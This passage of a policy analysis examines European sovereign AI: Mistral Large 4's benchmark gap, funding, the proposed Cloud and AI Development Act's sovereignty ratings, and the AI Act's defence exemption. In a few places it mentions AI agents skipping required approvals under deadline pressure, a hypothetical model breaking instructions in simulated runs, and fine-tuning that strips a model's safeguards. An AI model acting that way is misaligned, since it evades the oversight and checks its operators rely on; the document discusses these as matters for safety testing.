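
OpenEuroLLM, a smaller public project, is even more open. It trains models on several European supercomputers and promises to publish the data, code and evaluation methods along with the weights, which few developers of open-weight models do. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. These are useful for research and for smaller European languages, but far too small to replace a frontier model.

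The European Frontier AI Initiative still exists mostly in name. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the European Commission says it will continue working with France and Germany to set up the initiative, but gives no budget or timetable. The initiative is meant to make research bets, attract talent and help new companies spin off. The Commission also promises a working group with ENISA, the European Defence Agency and the member states on the security risks of frontier models in defence and dual-use systems. This group would connect the civilian effort to the military one, where the buyers are national ministries.

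France and Germany also plan to buy AI together for their civil services. In November 2025 they announced a partnership with Mistral and SAP, the German business-software company. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a press release from Germany's digital ministry, describes software for managing public money and staff, automatic invoice checks, and assistants that help officials draft documents and citizens fill in forms. SAP would provide most of the underlying system and Mistral the models. The four parties planned to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026 and put selected uses into service between 2026 and 2030, under a board chaired by ministers from both countries.

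The consequences for safety differ from those in defence. An assistant that wrongly tells a family they are ineligible for a benefit can do serious harm without the dangerous capabilities that frontier evaluators look for. The press release promises "explainability, auditability and traceability", which would help a citizen contest such an error, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate that an assistant must meet before officials may use it.

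### Mistral Large 4 and the gap to the frontier

Mistral Large 4 is the most capable model that European governments can now buy from a European developer. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and the weights at the end of the month. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, a risk that many Europeans saw in the events of June.

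Large 4 has about one trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each piece of text. Its design, called a mixture of experts, sends each piece through 4 of 128 specialised parts, plus one shared part. This saves computing power, but the user's machines must still hold the whole model in memory, which takes about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. A ministry can afford such machines, but a town hall would probably use someone else's service. The licence lets anyone download, modify and use the weights, although companies need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model as a service.

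Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch, on text in more than 160 languages, using 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Leading developers use far more chips. Training Large 4 took about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Before releasing the weights, Mistral let state authorities and other vetted partners test a version with fewer restrictions.

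Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. It released version 5 in late October, and all the scores below come from that version. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports the score for Large 4 from a minor update, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports the score for Anthropic's newest model.

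| Model | Developer's home country | Weights public at the time of testing | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | No | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
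| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | 26 |

Large 4 scores less than half as much as Fable 5.2, and ten points below Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was the best Western open-weight model at its release, according to Mistral's model card, but several Chinese ones are ahead. A higher score on the index doesn't always make a model more useful. Fable 5.2 needed about 44 minutes and $27 for an average task at this setting, and an office that wants letters summarized has no reason to pay that. A gap this large is much more worrying when the task is to find flaws in a power company's software before an attacker does.

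The gap also depends on the test. On an earlier version of the index, the preview of Large 4 scored 38, one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Even on that version, it trailed open models from four Chinese companies, as Downing reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026). Version 5 is harder, and 60 percent of it relies on private questions or hidden answers, so developers have less chance to train their models for it. When the index moved to version 5, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Older, public tests may have made open models in general look closer to the frontier than they were.

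Mistral's claims are stronger than the independent results support. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and cites FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes to real software are good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. In Mistral's chart, Large 4 scores 19.7 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 19.3 percent. Artificial Analysis ran the test with its own agent software and got 28 percent for a recent version of the DeepSeek model and 46 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The software around a model can change its score by more than the 0.4-point lead Mistral cites. In another comparison Mistral published, human graders who did not know which model was which preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's on 78 percent of prompts.

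Cybersecurity is Large 4's best field, and the one where a government would most want it to do well. Mistral reports that it scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. A model that doesn't refuse is an advantage for a defender who needs the work done, but the scores are little evidence of which model is more skilled, and they can't confirm Arthur Mensch's claim that Mistral's models find the same flaws as Mythos. On a broader cybersecurity index, Large 4 scores 51 percent, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56 and 57 in Mistral's own chart.

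A European ministry that wants open weights and the best general performance would therefore choose a Chinese model. If it buys Mistral's instead, it gives up some capability for a supplier it trusts more. That can be sensible for military software, but the ministry should know how much capability it would lose on its own tasks, and public benchmarks show this only roughly.

### The money

In its July action plan, the Commission says that developing sovereign frontier AI will require "hundreds of billions" of euros, and that public money can cover only part of this. The total is presumably at least €200 billion, but the Commission gives no breakdown or timeframe for the spending.

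Much less money has been committed so far. Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion (蕃新聞). Domyn raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90 percent of it debt, to expand its Colosseum supercomputer in southern Italy (Stanciuc 2026, *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*). EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer in Finland. The Commission counts €200 million for AI in cybersecurity by the end of the current EU budget, and plans to put €100 million into young defence technology companies, including some in AI. Together with the French ministry's €130 million for 2024, these sums come to a little under €5 billion, or about 2.5 percent of €200 billion.

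The total is only a rough guide because it leaves out other national programmes and private investments, and some of the money it includes will pay for things other than models. The largest missing item is the "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. The EU opened a call for seven of them on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for such sites in early 2025. Counting all of it would raise the total to about €25 billion, an eighth of the lowest plausible reading of the Commission's figure. To close the rest of the gap, the Commission has proposed a new European fund that would buy shares in technology companies and attract private investors, but it is still consulting governments on the proposal.

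Competing at the frontier costs "hundreds of billions", but a useful model costs far less. Large 4's main training run used 3,800 chips for two months, or about 5.5 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour cost $5, the computing cost less than $30 million, excluding staff, data, experiments and later training. Europe can pay for several such models a year, but not yet for the data centres that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to train theirs, and a new generation of models may need even larger data centres.

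The same budgets also have to pay for testing. In the action plan, the Commission notes that most leading external evaluators that test models before release are based outside the EU. It promises to support a European evaluation centre in 2027 but doesn't say how much money the centre will get. Evaluation costs far less than training, so even a small share of the new money would make a difference, but a government that is behind on capability will be tempted to spend it on chips.

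Much of the spending on chips will go to American companies. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia hardware, and Domyn is expanding Colosseum with Nvidia. For LUMI-AI, the EU chose Bull, a manufacturer owned by the French state, and European cooling and network technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The processors come from AMD, a California company.

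## Does a sovereignty rating say whether a model is safe?

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would rate cloud services by how free they are from foreign control, and would require public bodies to buy services with a high enough rating. Buyers could not use the rating to judge whether an AI model is safe, because it doesn't cover models. It could still affect which models ministries use, since those without large servers of their own have to reach models through someone else's cloud.

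The law is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June as part of the Tech Sovereignty Package. Much of it concerns building data centres and funding research. The ratings are meant to reduce dependence on non-EU cloud providers. EU companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since.

### Cloud services or AI models?

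Summaries of the proposal differ on what the ratings cover. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* calls them "cloud/AI" levels. Two law firm summaries also differ: Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* treats purchases of cloud services and AI systems together, while Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes requirements for cloud services only.

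Recital 10, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law, supports the narrower reading. It counts online access to an AI system as a cloud service but excludes the "AI system itself and its underlying model". If a ministry uses a chatbot online, the rating therefore covers the company that runs the service, its machines and staff, and the software around the model. A European cloud company could probably earn a high rating for a service that runs Alibaba's Qwen. A ministry that downloads a model onto its own servers isn't buying a cloud service, so it would have no rating to consult.

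A separate article of the Act does apply to AI systems. It would require public bodies that buy innovative cloud services or AI systems to give bidders credit for using European software, hardware and research, regardless of how the system performs in tests. The Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120 for this, and the credit must not decide the contract.

The Act also covers models directly where it funds them. To become a "frontier AI priority project" and receive public computing time, a project must be pioneering, involve at least three member states and pool their computing resources. The Act sets no safety condition for these projects, although the Commission wants to support research into testing AI agents.

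### The risk assessment

National governments, rather than individual hospitals or tax offices, would assess the risks. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, each government would list the public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve "public order". EU institutions would do the same for their own work. The list can include energy, transport and health as well as policing, justice, border management, national security and defence.

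The government chooses level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity on the list. It has to consider how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state obtained it unlawfully, and what would happen if the service stopped, but it doesn't have to consider what would happen if the service gave wrong answers.

Public bodies would then have to buy services at the chosen level, or at level 1 for activities not on the list. A public body whose current supplier falls short would have up to 12 months to switch. It could make an exception if no adequate rated service exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost far too much. The first exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a cyberdefence team that needs the best available model could argue that no rated service is comparable.

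The rules also cover defence ministries. The Commission would write the assessment method, and would have to explain how governments should use the highest level for their most critical activities, including defence. A targeting system would presumably need level 4, but a system for booking barracks might not. Governments would send their results to the Commission, which could impose a different level if it disagreed. Defence ministries may well resist this, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

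### The four levels and who checks them

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). In simplified form, they are:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed if the owner cannot cut off the service or reach the data | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Not allowed |
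| Machines | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | Sensitive data never leaves the EU |
| Staff | Outside support allowed under safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
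| Software | No detailed criteria | List of all components; source-code audits of security-relevant foreign ones; a plan to replace them | As level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| First check | The provider | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

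Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the government before they are known to have been exploited. That would probably bar companies under Chinese control, because China has had such a rule since 2021. From level 2 upwards, no foreign company may train its AI on data from the service. The European cybersecurity certificate in the table doesn't exist yet. ENISA has been working on it, and national certificates would take its place until then.

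The criteria exclude hardware, so American chips don't count against a European service, but the software that runs them might. Developers usually run models on Nvidia chips with Nvidia's own software, and at level 4 no foreign company may have effective control over a component's development. An auditor who read this strictly could refuse level 4 to most European AI services, including Mistral's.

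For level 1, the provider assesses itself and sends a statement to the national authority in its home country. Statements from small and medium-sized companies are accepted without a check. For the higher levels, the provider chooses and pays an independent auditor, whose fee must not depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is positive, the national authority has 60 days to examine the evidence, and other countries then have another 60 days to object. The Commission settles disputes between the countries, and an auditor reviews the rating every year.

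These auditors need expertise in cloud services but don't have to know how to evaluate an AI model, so the scheme would create a market for sovereignty audits without adding to Europe's small supply of model testers.

### When a foreign supplier can reach level 3

A company under foreign control can apply for level 3 only if the Commission has approved its home country. The country must meet six conditions:

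- The EU recognises its protection of personal data as adequate.
- Its government cannot use its power over the provider to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.
- Its government cannot force the provider to disrupt or degrade the service, or to apply sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law.
- It has no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
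- Its cloud market is open to EU companies.
- It gives EU companies equivalent access to public contracts for cloud services.

Approval only lets the company apply. The company still has to pass the audit, employ EU citizens and show that its foreign owner can't interrupt the service. The Commission can also withdraw approval if the country stops meeting the conditions.

The condition on state-of-the-art technology soon looked prescient. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that the suspension of a leading American model came nine days after the Commission presented the package. It is hard to see how the United States would meet the condition on disrupting services. Washington could argue that it has no such measure in place now that it has withdrawn the June order, but the Commerce Department can issue another. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, all of which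 the Commission consulted while drafting the law, look like better candidates.

The technology condition is also flawed because it makes no exception for safety measures. Suppose Japan let a regulator hold back a model until its developer had fixed a dangerous fault. Under a literal reading of the condition, that law would impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, and Japanese cloud companies could lose their route to level 3. Yet the AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to restrict or withdraw models. The condition on disruption already has an exception for measures that are legitimate under EU or national law, and Parliament and the Council could add the same exception to the technology condition.

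### What safety tests measure instead

A safety assessment can cover a model's dangerous capabilities, its resistance to misuse, and its reliability, which testers measure by counting how often it gets a task wrong. They can also study how it behaves under pressure, for instance by giving an AI agent a deadline it can meet only by skipping a required approval.

| What someone examines | Sovereignty rating | Model safety assessment |
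| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership, staff and location | Yes | Not usually |
| Software supply chain | Yes | Partly: signs of tampering with the model |
| Cybersecurity | Yes, by certificate | Partly: protection of the weights from theft |
| Continuity of service | Yes | Not usually |
| Dangerous capabilities | No | Yes |
| Resistance to misuse | No | Yes |
| Reliability of the answers | No | Yes |
| Behaviour under pressure | No | Yes |

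Sovereignty and safety overlap most clearly in security. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can strip out its safeguards, so a cloud service that keeps thieves out also reduces misuse. Continuity also matters for safety if a hospital depends on the service. Supply-chain checks overlap with safety less than they appear to. Auditors may read source code to check that nobody can disable or tamper with the software remotely, but reading the program that runs a model won't reveal a flaw that someone has trained into its weights.

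Under the annexes, auditors would ask for model cards, in which developers describe a model and often report its test results. But the auditors need these only to establish what data went into the model and whether customers' data leaves the EU. An auditor could therefore see poor safety results in a model card and still correctly give the service a positive opinion.

The criteria might discourage safety measures in two ways. From level 2, a provider must prevent its foreign owner from degrading the service. Anthropic arguably degraded its service for safety reasons when it sent flagged requests to a weaker model. Providers must also show contracts under which they process data only to deliver the service and not for any "secondary purpose". A developer that stores conversations to study attempts at misuse would have to persuade the auditor that this is part of delivering the service. The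 Commission probably intended neither result and could prevent each with a sentence of guidance.

### Two invented suppliers

Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant to answer hospital staff's questions about medicines, and its government requires sovereignty level 3 for this work. Two fictional companies bid.

Bluffton, an American company, has a German subsidiary that runs a closed frontier model in a data centre near Frankfurt, with staff who live in the EU. Government and private testers spent weeks testing the model. Without its safeguards, it gave real help with attacking a hospital network. The safeguards stopped every method the testers tried except one, and Bluffton then fixed that weakness. In a hospital trial, 2 percent of the model's answers were wrong, and in simulated agent work it broke an instruction in 1 of 200 runs.

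Marenne has European owners, employs EU citizens and runs its open-weight model in its own French data centre. It has a "substantial" cybersecurity certificate and meets the software criteria for level 3. Marenne has published the model's scores on three public benchmarks, but nobody has tested the model in a hospital or checked it for dangerous capabilities.

| | Bluffton | Marenne |
| --- | --- | --- |
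| Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Level 2 | Only if the German subsidiary could keep the service running despite an American order | Yes |
| Level 3 | Only if the Commission approves the United States | Yes |
| Level 4 | No | Perhaps, with a "high" certificate and no foreign-controlled software |
| Dangerous capabilities | Serious | Unknown |
| Resistance to misuse | Strong in tests | Unknown; anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy |
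| Reliability | 2 percent of answers wrong | Unknown for hospital work |
| Behaviour under pressure | Broke an instruction in 1 of 200 runs | Unknown |

Marenne does better on sovereignty and would get the contract unless an exception applied, but its rating is no reason to expect fewer wrong doses. The rating doesn't show that Marenne's model is unsafe, either. The model may answer questions about medicines well, and if it is less capable than Bluffton's, it may also be less useful to a hacker. The ministry has to find out, and the Act lets it make a hospital trial a condition of the contract. If Marenne failed the trial and no other rated service passed, the ministry could claim an exception and buy from Bluffton.

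Looking only at the test results would be just as unwise, because Bluffton's error rate is no use to a pharmacist once the US government has ordered the service to stop.

The ministry might also get both. Suppose Bluffton licensed its weights to a European cloud company, which ran them on isolated machines with its own staff. The service might then reach level 3, although it is unclear whether Bluffton would count as a subcontractor and so be subject to the ownership rule too. The model's test results would barely change, because the weights are the same. The ministry would only need to check that the cloud company had also kept Bluffton's safeguards in place.

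### The case for rating control separately

Defenders of the scheme can reply that control comes first because nobody can properly inspect a model that someone else can withhold. This argument has considerable merit. ENISA had to wait for access to Mythos, whereas any laboratory with enough computing power could start testing Marenne's model today. With the weights, testers can also examine the model's internals and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

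UK AISI tested Mythos from the start even though Britain owned no part of it. Testers can get access by agreement, and a government with full control of a model may never test it. Control makes inspection easier and protects it if the US government changes its mind, but a sovereignty rating doesn't make anyone responsible for doing the inspection.

The other reply is that safety belongs in other laws. The Commission notes in its explanatory memorandum that the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but doesn't cover sovereignty, which the new law would. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Act already addresses risks such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, from training onwards. Separate laws make sense here because a single score for ownership and safety would let a supplier offset poor safety with European ownership.

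The division works less well for defence. The new law would have governments check who controls a military cloud service, but the AI Act doesn't apply to an AI system that only the military uses. EU law could then require a defence ministry to check its supplier's shareholders but not how often the system picks the wrong target.

Civilian buyers could also misread the rating. The Commission expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) predicts that the framework will change how companies deliver software in Europe. If "level 4" becomes a selling point for AI services, some customers will think it rates the model itself. The Commission could easily prevent this with a note in the public register of rated services that the rating doesn't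 cover AI models.

### Where the proposal stands

The Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* procedure file. A law firm expects the sovereignty levels to be one of the main points of dispute when the two negotiate (Inside Global Tech, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, 2026).

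Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported on 11 November that Parliament had presented a draft report on the Act that month. Parliament has yet to settle its position. One dispute is over private companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the Commission's text, assessing their own risks is voluntary, but the Commission can make it compulsory in justified cases. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that Europe's large telecoms operators like the direction of the draft report but are wary of extending mandatory requirements to private operators. Connect Europe's own position paper (2026) supports common sovereignty criteria if they are proportionate.

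Others object to the whole design. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) gives the view of CCIA, a technology industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future have the opposite worry, that the law will probably preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission presents dependence as a question of sovereignty but handles it as an information-security risk.

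The buying rules would apply a year after the law enters into force. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, governments would have to finish their first risk assessments by mid-2028, and some public bodies could keep an unsuitable supplier until mid-2029. Many of the models they use today will be obsolete by then.

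## What does the AI Act's defence exemption leave out?

The AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national security systems doesn't mention AI models, which have their own chapter in the Act. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore keeps its duties when an army becomes a customer. Those duties become uncertain when a ministry retrains the model or commissions its own, the arrangements that give a government the most control.

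### The three paragraphs of Article 2(3)

The exemption is in Article 2(3), and recital 24 explains how to apply it. *Article 2 Scope*, an online edition by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has both texts. The first paragraph of Article 2(3) excludes areas that EU law doesn't cover from the Act and protects the member states' powers over national security. The next paragraph exempts systems that someone puts on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does so.

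The exemption therefore depends on the purpose and not the user, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the same reading. A private company that uses facial recognition to gather intelligence for a national intelligence agency is outside the Act. A defence ministry has no blanket exemption, and if it used AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs, it would find it hard to call that a military purpose. The French Gendarmerie, a military force that also does ordinary police work, could be exempt when it uses software on a mission abroad but subject to the Act when it uses the same software in a burglary case.

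The word "exclusively" matters most to suppliers. A company that offers one system for both national security and police work must make it comply with the Act. An intelligence service that buys the system can still use it for national security without following the Act, and an army can likewise use any civilian product for military purposes. A military system comes back into scope if someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian, police or public security purposes, and that user must make sure it complies. France's domestic intelligence service would thus be outside the Act when it uses ArgonOS against terrorists, but ChapsVision would have to make the same AI functions comply if it sold them to police forces.

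The Act normally applies to foreign companies that run an AI system outside the EU if people use its output inside the EU. The last paragraph exempts these companies if the output is used only for defence. Suppose an American contractor runs a system in Virginia that marks vehicles on satellite images, and sends the marked images to a European army. The contractor is exempt, but loses the exemption if it also sends the images to a police force.

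### Why the EU left defence out

Recital 24 bases the exemption partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military AI, it also cites the special position of defence policy in the treaty. It calls public international law, which includes the Geneva Conventions, the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

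Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, doubt that the treaty required an exemption. They rely on *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on national rules that made telecoms companies store customers' data. The EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't make EU law inapplicable just by invoking national security. Constantino and van der Linden also doubt that international law fills the gap, because courts enforce the law of war years after the harm, if at all.

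They concede that national law can provide some of the missing safeguards. A 2017 statute requires the Dutch intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act would. They worry about member states with weaker laws or a record of abuse.

Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, sees a more direct conflict between the exemption and the judgment. The Court limited the national security exception to activities that the state carries out itself, and held that EU rules apply when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. The AI Act exempts private companies too. Because the treaties rank above the Act, the Court could narrow the exemption. A government could reply that the judgment was about escaping a law that already applied, whereas here EU legislators set the limits of the Act themselves.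 Until the Court rules on this, suppliers can rely on the exemption as written.

### National security and public security

The AI Act exempts systems for national security but not those for public security, a distinction that EU law makes poorly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. EU law defines public security in almost the same terms, as protection against a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, such as the working of essential public services. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals fits both definitions.

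The Court distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. As Vogiatzoglou reads the case law, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns a general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. A judge can use that distinction to review an emergency order after the event, but it is little help to a company that must decide, before it sells a monitoring tool, which kind of threat its customers will face.

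Governments can't claim the exemption by treating road safety or the running of the courts as national security, and EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex have to follow the Act. Other EU law can still apply to exempt systems. For example, an intelligence service that feeds an exempt system with personal data from internet providers may still have to comply with data protection law, but that law doesn't require anyone to test what a foundation model can do.

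### Why the exemption may not cover models

The law also distinguishes between a model and a system. Under recital 97, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model is not an AI system on its own. The Commission's first draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them, and they are the only part of the Act that addresses models, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

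The defence exemption in Article 2(3) applies to "AI systems". The same article's exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release apply to "AI systems or AI models". Since the legislators named models there but not in Article 2(3), there is good reason to think that the defence exemption doesn't cover them.

The best counterargument rests on the opening paragraph of Article 2(3), which limits the whole Act, including the chapter on models. A ministry could argue that letting the AI Office inspect a classified model would interfere with its national security powers. That argument is weak for a model that any company can buy, but much stronger for one that has never left the ministry's network.

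### When a model is on the market

The Act gives model developers duties only once they place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. For AI systems, the Act also applies when an organisation puts one into service for its own use.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "placing on the market" broadly. They list online access, public downloads, cloud services, physical copies and copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by installing the model on a ministry's servers instead of selling access online.

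Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's internal use of its own model counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

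### The compute thresholds

The Act and the guidelines sort models by how much computation went into training them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, a typical amount for a model with a billion parameters.

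The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but the model's safeguards don't affect its classification. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute that it considers equally capable.

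Mistral Large 4 is probably close to the threshold. Its main training run took about 5.5 million chip-hours, or 2×10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Assuming each chip averaged 5×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total was about 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips may have run at half or twice that speed. A developer whose model is slightly above the threshold but well behind the leading models could ask the Commission to lift the classification, since the Commission considers both benchmark scores and how far the computation exceeds the threshold.

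A general-purpose model can therefore carry duties into an army that is itself exempt. How far depends on how the army gets the model and what it does next:

| Case | Duties for the AI system | Duties for the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An army uses a public model | None | The developer keeps them |
| The army tunes that model on defence data | None | Probably none for the army; the developer may keep some if it did the tuning |
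| A ministry has its own model | None | Disputed |
| A military system goes to the police or a grid operator | Yes, with a possible exception for national security | Yes, if someone thereby places a general-purpose model on the market |

### An army uses a public model

Suppose a company publishes a model that took 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, and an army connects the model to its maps and drone footage. Because the company has placed the model on the market, it must do the same safety work as if it had only civilian customers. The army benefits from this work but doesn't have to do any of it, because its system is exempt.

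But the company's evaluations don't cover the system that the army builds, and they may be based on less information over time. The company must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Act doesn't require the army to tell the company about failures, and the army has good reasons to keep them secret.

A Chinese company that offers its model's weights for download in the EU has the same duties as a European one. But if the company clearly rules out use in the EU, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a system there as the model's provider, the Act's term for the developer or other body that bears the duties. If an army ignores such a ban and downloads the weights, the Act leaves two possibilities. The army may become the provider, because it has put a system containing the model into service in the EU, or there may be no provider, because that system is exempt. I don't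 expect the AI Office to take action against an army to settle the question.

### An army tunes the model on defence data

Suppose the army trains the model further on intelligence reports, using 5×10²³ FLOP. At the speed assumed for Large 4 and $5 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $1.4 million. The Commission generally treats an organisation that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, which for this model is 10²⁵ FLOP. The army has used 1.7 percent of the original computation, about a twentieth of the threshold.

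The threshold changes if the army neither knows the original model's training compute nor can estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the army's tuning is still well below it. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, and the same tuning uses 15 times that amount. An army could therefore cross the threshold by tuning a modest, poorly documented model, yet stay below it when tuning a far more dangerous one.

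The one-third rule is only an indicator of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. On a narrow reading, 1.7 percent is too little to make the army a provider. A wider reading could make it one, because a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals and so change its risk considerably. The wider reading fits the rule's purpose better, but it may make no difference here, because a provider also has to place the model on the market, and an army that keeps its tuned copy to itself doesn't supply it to anyone.

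The answer may change if the original developer does the tuning, as Mistral will for the French armed forces. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, points out that further training by the developer, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model's life. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must assess that risk throughout the model's life. Read literally, this duty extends to the version the developer tunes for the ministry. The ministry could object that this version serves only defence and that the national security clause protects it.

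On the literal reading, someone is responsible under EU law for a tuned model's safety if a ministry pays the developer to tune it, but nobody is if the ministry does the work itself. The Commission would look at who controls the weights to decide whether the developer or the ministry had modified the model. A government that holds the weights and tunes them with its own staff gains independence, but it also moves the tuned model further from the Act's reach.

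### A ministry has its own model

A ministry that wants a model for its sole use can order one from a company or train one in-house. If a company develops the model and delivers it under contract, the Act's wording suggests that its rules apply. The company has supplied a model for payment and copied it onto a customer's infrastructure, and the Act doesn't require a second customer. If training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have to notify the Commission, perhaps before training was finished.

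Governments would resist this reading because the notification would reveal a possibly secret project to Brussels, and the AI Office could then ask for documents about the core of a system that the Act deliberately exempts. The ministry could invoke the opening paragraph of Article 2(3), or deny that a classified defence contract is part of the "Union market". It could also have the model developed under its own name. The ministry would then be the only possible provider, and it would not be placing anything on the market.

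The Act is less likely to cover a model that a defence ministry trains in-house. France's defence AI agency could in principle train one on the ministry's classified supercomputer, without a supplier or a sale. The closest legal discussion concerns AI companies that use their best models only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) considers it an open question whether the Act covers those models. Article 2(1) suggests that it doesn't, because it applies to models only once someone places them on the market. But under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market".

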